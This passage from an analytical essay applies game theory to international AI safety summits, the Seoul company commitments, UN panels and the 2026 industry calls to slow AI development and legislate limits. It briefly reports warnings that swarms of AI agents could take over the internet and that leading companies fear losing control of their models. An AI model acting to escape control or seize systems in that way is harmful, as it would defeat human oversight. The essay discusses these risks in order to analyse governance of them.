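| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | The US and the UK | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries, including the US and China, and two international organizations | No leading AI power | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | The US, China, Google and Meta | Share alerts about serious incidents |

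The Bletchley Declaration comes closest to the public announcement that would solve the email game. The United States and China both acknowledged that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and each saw the other do so. But they did not agree on what to do. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test AI models, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led an international report on AI safety that grew out of the summit. The institutes and the report produced information about the danger but did not commit anyone to restraint. At the Seoul summit, China did not join the ministers' statement.

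At the Paris summit, the French hosts shifted attention from safety to the benefits of AI. The British government refused to sign the summit's statement, saying it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. US Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. His speech was also a public signal, because everyone in the room heard that the United States meant to go fast and knew that everyone else had heard it. A summit can therefore make racing the focal point as easily as restraint.

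The United States rejoined the signatories for the New Delhi declaration, but the declaration was voluntary and contained no concrete commitment to restrain development. Separately, AI companies agreed to publish statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Because the declaration requires so little, near-universal agreement to it gives governments no reason to expect restraint from each other. Similarly, ratification of a treaty on the laws of war is most informative when some states would rather not ratify it.

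The Paris Call contains more demanding commitments but has fewer signers, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Each signer can decide when testing is appropriate, so none can clearly violate that promise. Google and Meta did not sign, so a company that will accept testing only once all its main rivals do has no reason to act yet. The call is too recent for its effects to be visible.

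### Did the companies keep their promises from Seoul?

The Seoul commitments differed by including a specific action and a date. Each company promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, setting out the level at which it would consider risks intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

The evaluator METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, out of 20 that had signed.

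| Framework | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| First published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| First published after it | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) |
| Not in METR's count | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The summit can't have caused the first three, so it led at most nine of the other 17 companies to publish. Other pressures could explain some of those nine. The European Union had passed a law that would regulate the most capable models from August 2025, and California's legislature had debated requiring safety plans. Companies also copy each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices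 had attracted them. He writes that after a few recruits did so, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but companies could plausibly copy each other in this way without a summit.

The timing is harder to explain without the summit. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published in February 2025, shortly before the summit or as it opened. The European rules were still six months away, and neither recruitment nor imitation explains why six companies published at almost the same time. xAI's draft did not cover its existing models. The company promised a final version by May 2025, when there was no summit, and did not publish it until August. The summit's date therefore probably had an effect, though perhaps more on when companies published than on whether they did.

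But even a company that intends to race can easily publish a framework. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is more demanding, though each company set its own limits for it. Some have also made clear that their restraint depends on their rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI added to its framework that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Both changes fit a stag hunt, in which companies will restrain themselves only if they expect others to, but they also fit a prisoner's dilemma in which companies want a way out of their promises.

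### The UN's panel, dialogue and deadline

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarize the evidence each year without telling governments what to do. The dialogue is a regular meeting open to every country, planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The United States rejects centralized international governance of AI and voted against the panel's membership in February 2026.

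Neither body commits anyone to a specific action. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on November 24, 2026, that the panel is meant to give all countries the same evidence and the dialogue is meant to give every country a voice (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The panel could matter most where governments disagree about the danger, because a less worried side may race even if it trusts the other. But the panel can narrow that disagreement only if both sides trust it, and American opposition makes that less likely.

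The day before, Guterres had spoken at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, and called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. As a first step, he suggested that countries agree on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The summit's statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports.

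Guterres's call has a deadline, as the Seoul commitments did, but the governments that would have to meet it have not promised to. The companies that made the Seoul commitments agreed to publish before a particular summit, where their failure would be noticeable. "Within a year" is a weaker focal point unless governments tie it to a meeting, such as the next AI summit, which Switzerland is due to host in 2027.

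### The calls to slow down in 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not commit its signatories to slowing down. It may have mattered most inside the companies, where employees who worried privately couldn't tell how many colleagues felt the same. More than a thousand public signatures showed everyone at once that many did.

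On September 12, the head of Anthropic also argued, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. One of the warnings, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), was that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed on social media that a slower pace was needed.

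The leaders of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace, and each could see that the others had done so, which is the kind of public signal that coordination in the email game requires. But Aumann's objection applies fully, because each company would gain if the other three slowed down, whatever it planned to do itself. The leaders also didn't agree on a speed. Amodei wrote that progress would "still seem fast", so outsiders would struggle to tell a company that had slowed down from one that had not.

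Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the AI industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. If everyone slows down, the leader keeps its lead. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that Amodei's concern was insincere. In the model by Roussel and colleagues described earlier, a company that is well ahead has more to fear from losing control of its AI than from its rivals, so honest worry and self-interest would both lead it to call for a slowdown.

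Amodei's September plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with such evaluators.

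That commitment answers Aumann's objection better than the call itself. A company that planned to race in secret would want its rivals to slow down, but it would not want outsiders watching from inside its offices. Accepting evaluators is therefore more informative than promising restraint, if the evaluators can see what matters and report it freely (see "Third-party verifiers, from nuclear test monitoring to AI evaluation"). According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. A recommendation is less informative than a commitment, but each company can use it to decide what to look for in the others.

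### Why the companies turned to legislation

On November 30, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI could help build its successors. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of an Axios column, reports that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders said that labs should have to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. The Axios column, VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as pleading for strict limits on the same day. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes the column's conclusion that the companies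 "don't trust themselves, or each other" in an unregulated race.

The turn to legislation suggests that these leaders don't expect public agreement to be enough. Developers in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma prefer joint restraint to joint racing and would welcome a law that bound everyone. The leaders' support for legislation therefore doesn't show which game they are playing, though the game determines how effective the law has to be.

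Suppose the government stops each attempt to race with probability k, and a developer it stops has to restrain but faces no penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer whose rival restrains gets 4 by restraining. If it tries to race, it gets 5 if it succeeds and 4 if the government stops it, so trying is worthwhile unless the government never fails. In the stag hunt, suppose a developer expects its rival to try to race. The government will still stop the rival with probability k, and if k is above two-thirds, the developer does better by restraining, so joint racing is no longer stable. A government that sometimes fails to stop racing could therefore guarantee restraint in the stag hunt, which no summit can do. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would also have to punish the developers it stopped.

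A law could also help companies coordinate, because a 60-day wait would be the same for everyone and is far easier to check than a promise to slow down. It could protect them legally too, since competitors that agree among themselves to slow down may violate antitrust law. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes critics' objection that the companies want antitrust law suspended so that they can form a cartel.

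David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its regulation for its own benefit. Large companies can gain from expensive rules if smaller competitors can't afford to comply. The criticism is stronger for audits and risk assessments, which cost a small company proportionately more than a large one unless the law exempts it. It is weaker for a wait before using a new model to build the next one, which would most slow the leading companies, since they already use powerful models in this way. But if every company has to wait, the leaders also have less to fear from each other. Whether the rules would reduce the danger doesn't depend on the companies' motives, but those motives are a good reason not to let the companies write the details. Rules that seem to favor the leaders would also give other companies less reason to cooperate.

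*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposal was received coolly outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled, but that Democratic leaders have supported calls for a bill and their party takes control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Democrats may still face opposition from the White House.

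Even if Congress passed such a law, it would do little to restrain developers in China. Amodei opposes a general pause partly for this reason, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In September 2026, the United States and China established a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help each government learn about the other's accidents, but it won't show whether the other is racing.
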